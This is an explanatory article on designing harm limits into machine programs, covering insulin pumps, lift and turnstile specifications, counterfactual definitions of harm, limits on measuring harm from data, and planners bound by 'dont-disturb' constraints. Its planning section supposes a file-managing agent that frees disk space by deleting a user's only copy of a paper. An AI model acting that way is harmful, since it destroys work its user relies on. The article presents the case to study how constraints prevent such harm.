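# Building harm limits into a machine's program, and whether a machine can be made never to harm

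## Outputs, effects and guarantees

A harm limit is a rule in a machine's program that keeps the harm the machine does within a stated level. Engineers write such limits into insulin pumps, driverless cars and factory robots, and AI companies now set them for chatbots. The stated level, or harm bound, may be zero, a small probability, an expected amount, or a physical quantity such as the force a robot arm may exert on a person. Harm here means, roughly, making someone worse off than if the machine had taken some stated default action, such as giving no treatment.

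Under a never-harming design, the machine causes no harm in any permitted course of events, given stated assumptions. A minimally harming design allows some harm but keeps it as low as possible, either balanced against benefit or under a fixed limit.

Most people know from fiction the demand that a machine never do harm. In his 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. The First Law says that a robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction, allow a human ...". The other two laws, which require robots to obey orders and protect themselves, give way to it. Researchers still use the First Law as a reference point. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, turned it into formal rules for a planning program, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reprints it among hand-written rule sets for robots.

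A robot that never moves obeys the ban on injuring people, but it fails in its duty to rescue them whenever it could have pulled someone out of the path of a car. If two people are in danger in different places and the robot can reach only one of them, it cannot fulfil the duty. Both rules concern what happens to people, which a program affects only indirectly.

### From command to effect

A program directly controls its outputs but not their effects. An output is what the program emits, such as a motor command, a dose, a sentence or a file operation. An effect is what an output changes in the world, including through people's reactions. For example, an automated insulin pump for people with diabetes reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and calculates how much insulin to give. Its output is the command it sends to the pump's motor (the actuator) to deliver, say, one unit. The effects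 start when the motor pushes insulin under the skin. The insulin enters the blood and lowers the person's blood sugar by an amount that depends on what they have eaten and whether they have just exercised. They may feel shaky and drink some juice, which raises their blood sugar again and is also part of the effect.

There is also a delay between a program's output and its effect. Most of the fast-acting insulins used in artificial pancreas systems start to act 10 to 15 minutes after injection and peak after one to two hours, according to *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop*. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* adds that the action may last up to eight hours and varies a good deal between patients, and that one patient's sensitivity to insulin can drift over hours to years. A program that sends a command every five minutes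 will therefore have sent a dozen or more further commands before a mistaken dose has its peak effect.

Software engineers described this situation in general terms in the 1990s. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses the example of a lift. The program can switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor, but it cannot move the car directly. Passengers want the car to stop at the floor, and whether it does depends on how the machinery behaves. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch low, which is acceptable. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 10 inches, the same commands leave it an inch and three quarters too high, enough to trip someone.

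### Goals and constraints

A goal is a quantity that a program is designed to increase. A constraint is a condition that the program must satisfy whatever its goal. For an insulin pump, keeping blood sugar close to a target is a goal, and never giving more than five units at once is a constraint.

The difference between weighing harm in a program's goal and limiting it with a constraint matters when a harmful action has a large benefit. Each action has a benefit B and a harm H. A program with harm in its goal picks the action with the highest B − λH, where λ is the weight it gives each unit of harm. A program with a constraint picks the action with the highest B among those for which H is no greater than a ceiling h. For example, a delivery robot might have a slow route with B = 5 and H = 0, and a fast one with B = 40 and H = 3. With λ = 10, the routes score 5 and 10, so the robot takes the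 harmful one. With a ceiling of h = 1, it takes the slow route, and would do so even if the fast route's benefit were 4,000. Raising λ to 20 would also make it take the slow route, but not if the fast route's benefit were 100.

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose the same separation for AI systems in general, which would pursue their goals within constraints based on rights such as the right to life. They worry that an unbounded reward can outweigh a penalty, so they suggest capping the reward. They would also combine the two methods by blocking any plan above a risk threshold and penalizing the remaining plans for smaller risks.

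Constraining what a machine does also differs from giving it the goal of preventing harm in the world. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, relies on this distinction in the January 2026 document that sets out how Claude should behave. The document lists a few "hard constraints", among them never giving serious help to people trying to make weapons capable of mass casualties. The constraints forbid Claude to assist such an attack but do not direct it to prevent one. In Asimov's terms, Anthropic has kept the ban on injuring and dropped the duty to rescue. Claude can therefore always comply with every constraint at once, because refusing to act never breaks one. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that Claude should not undermine human oversight even where doing so would stop someone else's far more dangerous attack.

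### Limiting outputs and limiting effects

Constraints on a program's outputs are easier to enforce than constraints on its effects. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features*, a page from the manual of an open-source insulin program, gives hard limits on the maximum background insulin rate that a user may set: 2 units an hour for a child, 5 for a teenager and 10 for an adult. To enforce such a limit, the program only has to compare two numbers it already has, which requires no knowledge of diabetes.

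"Blood sugar never below 70 milligrams per decilitre" is a constraint on an effect. If a person's sugar is at 180, each unit of insulin will eventually lower it by 50, and no food is on the way, the floor allows (180 − 70) ÷ 50 = 2.2 units. An output constraint of five units per dose would allow more than twice that, and the person could lose consciousness even though the dose was within the limit. Before a large meal, however, five units might be too few. The 2.2-unit limit also depends on the estimate that each unit lowers blood sugar by 50. If a long run has made the person more sensitive, so that each unit lowers it by 60, then 2.2 units will bring it down to 48.

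That figure of 50 is a very small world model, a description of the machine and its surroundings on which a calculation or proof relies. OpenAPS, an open-source design for automated insulin delivery, deliberately uses little more: the patient's usual background rates, their sensitivity to insulin, how long insulin acts and, optionally, how much they need for a given amount of carbohydrate. Other systems use a fuller mathematical model to predict glucose and choose the delivery rate from the prediction. *Coming of age*, a 2016 review of the field, notes that many control programs also have separate safety modules, which cap the delivery rate or the amount of insulin still active, or suspend delivery when glucose is low or falling. It makes sense to have both, because a model lets the program aim for a particular effect but may be wrong. A cap on the delivery rate is crude, but it still holds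 if the model is wrong.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what outcomes follow. The model for an insulin pump can be a handful of numbers, but a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed one, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world.

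Engineers often get round this difficulty by turning a limit on effects into a limit on outputs. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) give the example of a zoo turnstile, where entries must never exceed payments. The program receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It cannot make anyone pay, and it receives no signal when a visitor goes in. But visitors must push the barrier to enter and cannot push it while it is locked, so the program can meet the requirement by controlling the lock. According to Jackson and Zave, a programmer can implement a condition directly if it mentions only events that the program shares with its surroundings, restricts only events that the program controls, and depends only on what has already happened. "Do not harm anyone" fails all three tests, because the harm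 happens to a person, where the program cannot directly detect or control it, and usually happens later.

Turning a guarantee about a machine's outputs into one about their effects always depends on a fact about the world. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that, for some machines, a formal rule to keep a minimum distance from people may be enough to prevent harm, provided the machine has no other way of causing it. The rule would not be enough for a robot that can throw things.

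### What a guarantee asserts

A guarantee, in this field, is a conditional statement: if the assumptions hold, the constraint holds. Jackson writes it as

E, S ⊢ R

where E describes the surroundings, S describes how the machine behaves at its interface with them, and R is the requirement. The symbol in the middle means that R follows from E and S by logic, with no further knowledge of the world. Where E is false, nothing follows, even if the machine does everything in S.

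In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car a learned pedestrian detector and a fixed rule to brake when the detector reported someone close ahead. They then varied the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, who look small to the detector, some where the pedestrian crossed from left to right, and some with bad weather. The braking rule was sound, but it depended on the detector detecting the pedestrian.

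Bennaceur and colleagues allow three repairs: change the machine, restate the requirement more precisely, or write down the missing assumption, which narrows the operating domain (the conditions for which the machine is approved). In their example, extreme fog is a sign that the developers defined those conditions too broadly. The last repair calls for caution, because excluding fog makes the guarantee true again but protects nobody unless something also keeps the car off the road in fog.

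A guarantee can be very strong in a computer simulation, where its assumptions can be made true by construction. *Systematically In Silico Comparison of Unihormonal and Bihormonal Artificial Pancreas Systems* tested insulin control on virtual patients. The program had an exact model of each patient, which is not available for real patients, so it could calculate when to stop the insulin so that the lowest glucose level would be just above 70.

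Outside a simulation, a guarantee about harm needs at least five assumptions.

1. Harm is specified correctly. A floor of 70 is a stand-in for harm, and a pump can respect it while the patient's sugar climbs dangerously high.
2. The world model is accurate, and stays accurate once the machine is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the case of human drivers who become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them.
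3. The sensors report the true state. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) uses the example of train doors that must stay shut while the train moves. The software knows only the measured speed, so a faulty sensor can open the doors of a moving train.
4. The program and hardware work as designed. Jackson cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, as a case of failure through fairly ordinary programming errors.
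5. A safe action is available. A pump can stop giving insulin but cannot take any back, so after a large overdose stopping comes too late. Bajgar and Horenovsky recommend doing nothing as a fallback only "in cases where this is safe", and for a car in the fast lane of a motorway it may not be.

Small doubts about these assumptions add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real machine will comply. A pump that decides every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in a thousand, even a flawless proof justifies only about 75% confidence that the pump will comply for a single day. If ε is one in a million, the proof justifies about 90% confidence for a year.

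When one assumption fails, it can cause others to fail. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of learned world models, traces how an error in observation, prediction, execution or feedback can spread into unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates itself. A faulty sensor can therefore leave errors in the world model that remain after someone replaces the sensor.

Engineers can test most of these assumptions. They can compare a sensor with a better one, compare a prediction with what happened next, or run a motor on a bench. The specification of harm is harder to check because the only standard for it is what people judge harm to be, and people disagree.

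## What counts as harm, and whether it can be measured

A program that must keep harm below a limit needs a number for the harm each action would do. Sensors can measure a glucose level or a force, but they cannot measure harm, because harm depends on how what happened to a person compares with what would have happened otherwise.

### The counterfactual account

Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, an act harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. ("Counterfactual" describes a course of events that did not happen.) If a pump delivers a large dose of insulin and the person faints, whether the pump harmed them depends on how they would have fared without that dose. A surgeon's incision wounds the patient but usually doesn't count as harm, because the patient is better off on balance than they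 would have been without the operation.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. If a machine takes action a in circumstances x, and outcome y follows, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have happened instead. The other symbols are as follows.

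- ā is the default action.
- Y_ā is the outcome that would have followed the default action.
- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that this outcome would have been y*, given what did happen.
- U is utility, a number for how good a result is for the person affected, according to their own preferences.
- max{0, …} keeps a difference if the person would have been better off under the default action, and otherwise puts zero.

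The formula gives the harm once the outcome is known. The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after the action and would have lived under the default.

Expected benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A program that only maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of harm in exchange for an equal amount of benefit.

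Working out what would have happened if the action had been different requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each outcome from the action, the circumstances and unobserved background factors, such as a patient's genes. One changes the action, keeps the person's background factors the same, and calculates the new outcome.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

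Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so the survival rate is the same.

Their causal model has three independent background factors. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

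A patient on treatment 1 dies only if they are resistant and not robust. Any such patient would also have died untreated, so the expected harm is 0. A patient on treatment 2 dies if they are allergic. Half of the allergic patients are robust and would have lived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For every 1,000 patients, the model gives these numbers:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
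|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 500 | 400 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 200 | 100 |

In an example from Richens and colleagues, two treatments each save a net 300 lives, but treatment 2 does so by saving 400 people and killing 100 who would have recovered. They say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Survival rates alone give no reason for that preference.

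### Choosing the default action

Someone has to choose the default action in the formula, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a patient with this disease dies untreated. If the person who failed to treat them was a bystander with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is 0. If it was a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, and the harm is 0.6 because 60 per cent of patients who die untreated would have lived with that treatment.

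Harm by omission therefore depends on what the person or machine was supposed to do. Philosophers often discuss the case of someone who thinks of giving a friend a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would call this harm. If the default is not giving the clubs, the formula gives the same result. If the friend had already paid for them in a shop, the default is handing them over, and keeping them is harmful.

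*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) proposes that designers settle such questions for robots by defining a "sphere of responsibility" from the robot's task and abilities. On this view, a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the infection that follows, because it had taken on the task. A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing accidents on the floor above, but it may be responsible for phoning for help. This duty is much narrower than the one in Asimov's First Law.

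Because harm is measured by how much worse off an action leaves someone than the default action would, the default itself always has a harm of zero. Manufacturers could therefore easily meet a harm bound by choosing a lenient default. If the default for a driverless car is "whatever this car normally does", its normal driving is harmless by definition, however many people it hits. "No treatment" would be almost as lenient a default for an insulin pump, because people with type 1 diabetes die without insulin. A better default is the injections they would otherwise give themselves. A claim that a machine does no harm means little unless it comes with a default action that the people at risk would accept.

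### Harm that would have happened anyway

The counterfactual account can miss harm when something else was about to cause the same loss. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the formula gives a harm of zero, but Alice has plainly harmed him. The formula also undercounts the harm from treatment 2, which kills 200 patients in every 1,000, because it counts only the 100 whom the disease would have spared.

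Richens and colleagues deal with such cases by calculating harm along only some causal paths. In the theft, one can hold Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was, so she steals nothing. Without Alice's theft, Bob then keeps his clubs, so the harm is 1.

Richens and colleagues use two stories with the same causal structure to show that this method cannot be applied everywhere. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Alice harms Bob in both stories if one holds Eve's behaviour fixed, and in neither if one lets Eve act as she would have done without Alice's intervention. Most people would probably say that Alice harms him only in the theft story. The researchers conclude that an act's direct harm and its total harm are different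 quantities, and that anyone asking about harm has to specify which they mean.

### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, prefer a single definition for all these cases. They replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1. The person's outcome is worse than the default utility.
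- H2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if it also meets a third condition:

- H3. The alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here, from Halpern's earlier work. The test is whether changing the act changes the outcome when we are allowed to hold other facts at their actual values. Alice's theft passes because we can hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing.

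Their main example is a driverless car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway, 8 seconds before it would hit it. Its design gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him. This injures him, but less badly than hitting the other car would have. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and let the default utility be 1.

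Bob's outcome of 0.5 is below the default, which meets H1. To test H2, we hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary car. Bob would then have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence, so the swerve caused his injury and harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would in reality have led to the collision. Bob might reply that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as one of the car's options, the swerve was a strict harm. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, but it does not settle their dispute.

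The two groups have published criticisms of each other. Beckers and colleagues object that under the formula of Richens and colleagues, a default action can never do harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard drug, the obvious default is that drug, so the harm is zero even if the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and need not be the proper thing to do, so the drug's harm should be measured against no treatment. Beckers and colleagues also object that modellers who can choose which causal paths to include have too much freedom to get the answer they want.

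Richens and colleagues argue in turn that the definition of Beckers and colleagues counts some harmless decisions as harmful. They describe a soldier who is drowning in a river and an officer who decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had gone in, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead, so the officer could not have saved him. Under the definition, the officer still harmed him, because it allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire.

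Another objection concerns the default utility. If Alice steals Bob's only dollar and Eve replaces it, Bob ends up with what he expected to have. His outcome is not below the default, so by that standard Alice did not harm him.

The two definitions also give different results for the treatments. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) extend their definition to amounts of harm. They conclude that treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8), and that treatment 2 harms the 20% it kills, whether or not the disease would have killed them too. Richens and colleagues reply that in medicine a drug's harm is normally measured against a placebo. A drug that works less well than another for some patients is less beneficial to them, but doctors do not usually call it harmful.

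The version with a default action is more practical for a limit inside a program. A program can calculate it for a dose that may take any value, whereas the rival test requires searching through every alternative action and every set of facts that one might hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that this search is intractable in general, though they expect the models used for judging harm to be small. Their definition is better suited to investigating what caused a particular injury after a crash. Both definitions require people to agree on a default and to know what would have happened to the person otherwise.

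### What outcome data leave open

A trial can measure how many patients survive with a treatment and how many survive without it. It can't measure how many would survive only if untreated, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of patients in this last group the "fraction negatively affected". In the example with the two treatments, this fraction equals the expected harm.

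Kallus worked out when data can determine this fraction for outcomes that are either good or bad. His result assumes a randomized trial, or records that include every characteristic that influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. The fraction is then identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, if and only if for almost every type of person the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options. (The theorem also covers policies that treat only some people, in which case the condition applies only to those whom the two policies would treat differently.) Real treatments almost never meet this condition, because people with the same recorded characteristics usually have mixed results both with and without treatment.

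When the fraction is not identifiable, data can still confine it to a range. Let X stand for a person's recorded characteristics, μ₀(X) for the share of such people who do well without the treatment, and μ₁(X) for the share who do well with it. The limits are

lowest fraction = average over X of max{0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X)}

highest fraction = average over X of min{μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X)}

The lower limit holds because if treatment reduces the survivors in a group by some number, it must have harmed at least that many people. The upper limit holds because everyone the treatment harms would have lived without it and dies with it, so the number harmed cannot exceed either the number who would have lived untreated or the number who die treated.

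If 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, and nothing else is known, the share of patients harmed by the treatment is at least max{0, 0.5 − 0.8} = 0 and at most min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2. Treatment 1, which harms no patients, and treatment 2, which harms 10%, both fall within that range.

Kallus proves that the limits are as tight as the data allow, because every value between them fits the data. The 10% figure for treatment 2 depends on the allergy being equally common among robust patients and others. The harm would be 0 if only patients who would have died anyway had the allergy, and 20% if only robust patients had it. Survival would be 80% in every case, so even enlarging the trial from a thousand patients to a million would not show which case was true. Recording the cause of death would not be enough either, because a post-mortem might show that the drug killed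 someone, but not that they would have recovered without it.

### Narrowing the range

The better personal data predict outcomes, the more they narrow the range. Suppose a test could perfectly detect the allergy to treatment 2. Among the 20% of patients who test positive, half would live untreated and none would live treated, so both limits are 0.5. Among the rest, everyone would live treated, so both limits are 0. The overall fraction is then exactly 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. This example meets Kallus's condition because the test result determines each patient's outcome under treatment 2.

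A less accurate test gives a range. Suppose it flags the 20% of patients who are allergic and another 5% who are not. Of those flagged, a fifth survive treatment 2 and half would survive untreated, so the probability of harm in this group is between 0.3 and 0.5. For everyone else it is 0. The treatment therefore harms between 7.5% and 12.5% of all patients. Data unrelated to the outcome, such as a patient's house number, would leave the range at 0 to 20%.

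In a simulation by Kallus, the possible range for the share of people harmed shrinks from between 0 and 50% to a single value of 25% as personal characteristics become more predictive. He also applied the method to a French trial of help for unemployed people, which measured whether they found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public job counselling would have slightly raised the average employment rate. Without personal data, the change could have harmed nobody, but adding those data raised the lower limit above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found work under private counselling would therefore not have found it under public counselling. The method cannot identify them, though the obvious groups to check first are those that did worse on average.

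Assumptions about how people behave can also narrow the range. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies programs that give an expert a shortlist of answers and require them to choose from it. Such a program does harm when an expert who would have been right without the shortlist gets the answer wrong with it.

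Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 cases alone and get 800 right. The program's shortlist leaves out the correct diagnosis in 30 of those 800 cases and includes it in 150 of the 200 they get wrong. If we assume that a doctor who picks the right answer from a longer list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it, the program does harm in exactly those 30 cases, or 3% of the total. No experiment can test this assumption, because it compares how the same doctor would handle the same case with two different lists. An experiment can test the weaker assumption that doctors do at least as well on average with such a shorter list. Under that assumption, the program might also do harm in up to 150 other cases, so the rate of harm is between 3% and 18%. Both calculations use only the doctors' unaided answers, so developers can make them before anyone relies on the program.

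### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

Richens and colleagues argue that we can't always avoid the difficulty of measuring counterfactual harm by training a program on outcomes alone, with heavy penalties for bad ones. In their first example, Alice invests $80 and can expect a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by any number up to 20, cancel the investment and give her back $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. A common way to make such a program cautious is to have it maximize the average return minus a penalty for variance. An assistant with this objective never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It changes the size of her stake if the penalty is small, and cancels her investment if the penalty is larger. This happens because the objective penalizes the assistant for swings in the market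 that it didn't cause.

They also prove a general result about scores that depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Nearly all the objectives used in machine learning are scores of this kind, including those learned from human feedback. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action would give the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The theorem applies when there is a default action and at least two others, and the person's utility depends on the outcome. For any score of this kind, some change in how outcomes come about can lead a program that maximizes the average score to choose a strictly harmful action, even if engineers retrain the program after the change.

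The proof constructs two worlds with the same outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. To illustrate with the treatments, suppose a treatment 3 also saves 80% of patients and harms 10% in both worlds. In world A, only robust patients are allergic to treatment 2, so it harms 20%. In world B, only patients who would have died anyway are allergic to it, so it harms nobody. Each treatment has the same survival rate in both worlds, so any score based on outcomes must rank treatments 2 and 3 in the same order in both. A program that follows such a score does needless harm in world A if it prefers treatment 2, and in world B if it prefers treatment 3. If the two treatments tie, the program might choose either.

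The assumption about utility is weak. It requires only that, for any two actions, the best result of each is better for the person than the worst result of the other. It would fail for a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated, but for few others.

The theorem has other limits that matter more in practice. It shows that a harmful change exists, but not that it is likely, and a particular machine may never encounter one. It also assumes that engineers keep using the same score after the change. If they knew that treatment 2 had become more dangerous to robust patients, they could add a penalty for using it. But a move from world B to world A would not change the survival rates, so they would have to detect it another way, such as by testing patients for the allergy.

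Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for counterfactual harm from the score, which never leads to strictly harmful choices. But this requires the correct causal model, and Kallus's theorem implies that designers cannot generally learn that model from outcome data. To limit counterfactual harm, they have to get the missing information from biology, physics or an assumption.

### Learning from records with an assumed correlation

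*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, May 2026) presents a method that relies on an assumption of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a program uses the results of earlier actions to learn which actions to choose, usually with the aim of getting the best total outcome. The paper uses an invented example to show how this aim can harm individuals. Four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and reduces the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

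The method has two stages. The first estimates a harm rate for each recorded action, which is the probability that the action gives a worse outcome than a reference action for people in the same state. This stage then subtracts a multiple of that rate from the recorded outcome. The second runs a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted records.

To estimate the harm rate, one needs to know how a person's outcomes under the two actions are related. Li and colleagues assume that both outcomes follow bell curves with a known correlation, ρ. A correlation of 1 means that people who would do unusually well under one action would also do unusually well under the other, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The harm rate is then

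Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where r and σ are the average and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are the same quantities for the reference action, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If the chosen action is better by 1 point on average, and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% when ρ is 0, 16% when ρ is 0.5 and about 1% when ρ is 0.9. We cannot tell from records of outcomes which harm rate is right. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend trying a range of values for ρ. They also prove that, with enough data, the harm rate of the learned policy approaches that of the best policy for the penalized objective. The proof assumes that the chosen value of ρ is correct and that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the result.

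In simulations, where the outcomes of both actions are known, the method did less harm than ordinary reinforcement learning, random choice, and the policy that had generated the data. Its outcomes were second best. It was then tested on HIV treatment, using five years of monthly records for 8,916 synthetic patients and four drug combinations. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average outcome score of 6.06 with a harm rate of 27%. The new method scored between 4.90 and 5.70, with harm rates between 6.5% and 13%, depending on the size of the penalty and the value of ρ. The treatment choices in the records scored 3.35, with a harm rate of 38%.

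Li and colleagues describe the method as much safer "without compromising primary therapeutic effectiveness". This overstates the result, because the outcome score fell by 6% to 19%, though it stayed well above that of the recorded treatments. The harm rates are also less reliable than the outcome scores, because they come from the same assumed model that the method uses to avoid harm. The reported rate for ordinary reinforcement learning is 26.8% at all three values of ρ, although the formula makes it depend on ρ. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how much the result depends on ρ, the one number that cannot be estimated from the data.

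## Never-harming designs

Counterfactual harm is often impossible to calculate from data, so designers who want a machine to do no harm usually give it a list of forbidden effects, such as losing a file, striking a person or lowering blood sugar below 70. A design is never-harming with respect to such a list if no sequence of actions that the program permits leads to a listed effect in any course of events that the world model allows. A program that permits no actions meets this definition as long as nothing else can cause a listed effect, but it is much harder to design a useful machine that meets it.

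### A constraint against new damage

Weld and Etzioni built their version of the First Law into a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. A planner has a description of that situation and, for each action, a list of the conditions the action requires and the facts it changes. Their main example is a software agent that manages files. If its user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, it might do so by deleting the only copy of a paper.

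To prevent this, the user can add constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement about the world. For files, C could be "f is on a backup tape or f still exists", for every file f. Suppose a plan consists of the actions A₁ to Aₙ. Let W₀ describe the world before the plan starts, and Wⱼ the world just after action j. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every object that C could be about,

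if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C

where ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true in the world on the left. If C is true of an object at the start, it must still be true of it after every action. An agent that locked a fire exit and unlocked it again a minute later would break a constraint that exits stay unlocked.

The condition forbids only new violations. Weld and Etzioni imagine a constraint that Al Gore's files stay protected from other readers. If one of the files is readable at the start, the agent does not have to protect it, but it must not expose any others. A stricter rule that C must hold at all times would rule out every plan here, because C is false before the agent acts. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule of this stricter kind, in which a given condition must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during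 its search which situations make the forbidden condition unavoidable.

Because dont-disturb constraints forbid only new violations, they cannot contradict each other. If one user wants all doors unlocked and another wants them all locked, no agent can satisfy both. But if the first user says "never lock an unlocked door" and the second says "never unlock a locked one", the agent can satisfy both by leaving the doors as they are. A plan with no actions satisfies any set of these constraints because it causes no new violations, so designers never need to check the set for contradictions. Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can do that check for every set of ordinary constraints.

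The condition has a loophole, because it compares each later situation only with the initial one. If a file was readable at the start, the agent may protect it and then expose it again. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) closes the loophole with a different rule, under which a plan does harm if its outcome includes something bad that would have been absent if the agent had skipped some of the plan's actions. Exposing the file again breaks this rule, because skipping that step would have left the file protected. However, the rule allows harm that the agent repairs before the end, unless the designer adds a permanent record of each harm to the model. Checking a plan also takes a lot of computation, because the program may have to consider every combination of actions to skip, and a plan of 20 actions has more than a million.

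### Four responses to a threat

Weld and Etzioni's planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. For each effect of the action and each constraint, it calculates the circumstances in which the effect would break the constraint. If there are any, it can respond in four ways.

- **Disavow.** If the effect is already true in the initial situation, the planner may add the action, because it makes nothing worse.
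- **Confront.** Some effects occur only under certain conditions, and the planner can make sure that those conditions are absent. If emptying a folder would delete a paper only when the paper is in that folder, the planner can move the paper out first.
- **Evade.** The planner can make the constraint hold in some other way, despite the effect.
- **Refuse.** The planner can reject the action and look for another way to reach its goal.

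Suppose the agent considers deleting paper.tex to free up space. If the paper is not on tape, deleting it would break the backup constraint. The agent cannot disavow this effect, because the file exists, or confront it, because the delete command removes the file unconditionally. It can evade the problem by copying the paper to tape first, so that "on tape or still exists" remains true after the deletion. If it has no tape drive, it must refuse to delete the paper and look for something else to delete. If nothing else would free enough space, it should disobey the order.

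Each test is quick because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of effects and the length of the constraints. The whole search may take much longer, since the planner may have to look further for a safe plan, and it may never stop if none exists. Weld and Etzioni also propose weaker rules for messes that an agent may make and clean up, and for resources that it should use sparingly.

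Researchers still use similar constraints for robots. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) requires every valid plan to obey rules such as never placing a block on top of a fragile one. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) counts the dangers a plan triggers and treats the plan as safe only if the robot can carry it out and the count is no higher than a threshold. If the threshold is zero, a planner that accepts only safe plans is never-harming with respect to those dangers.

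### What the planner takes for granted

The planner's guarantee holds if the planner has complete and correct information about the initial situation, the agent's actions have fully predictable effects, and nothing else causes change. Weld and Etzioni took these assumptions from the standard planning methods of the time and described weakening them as the most important open problem.

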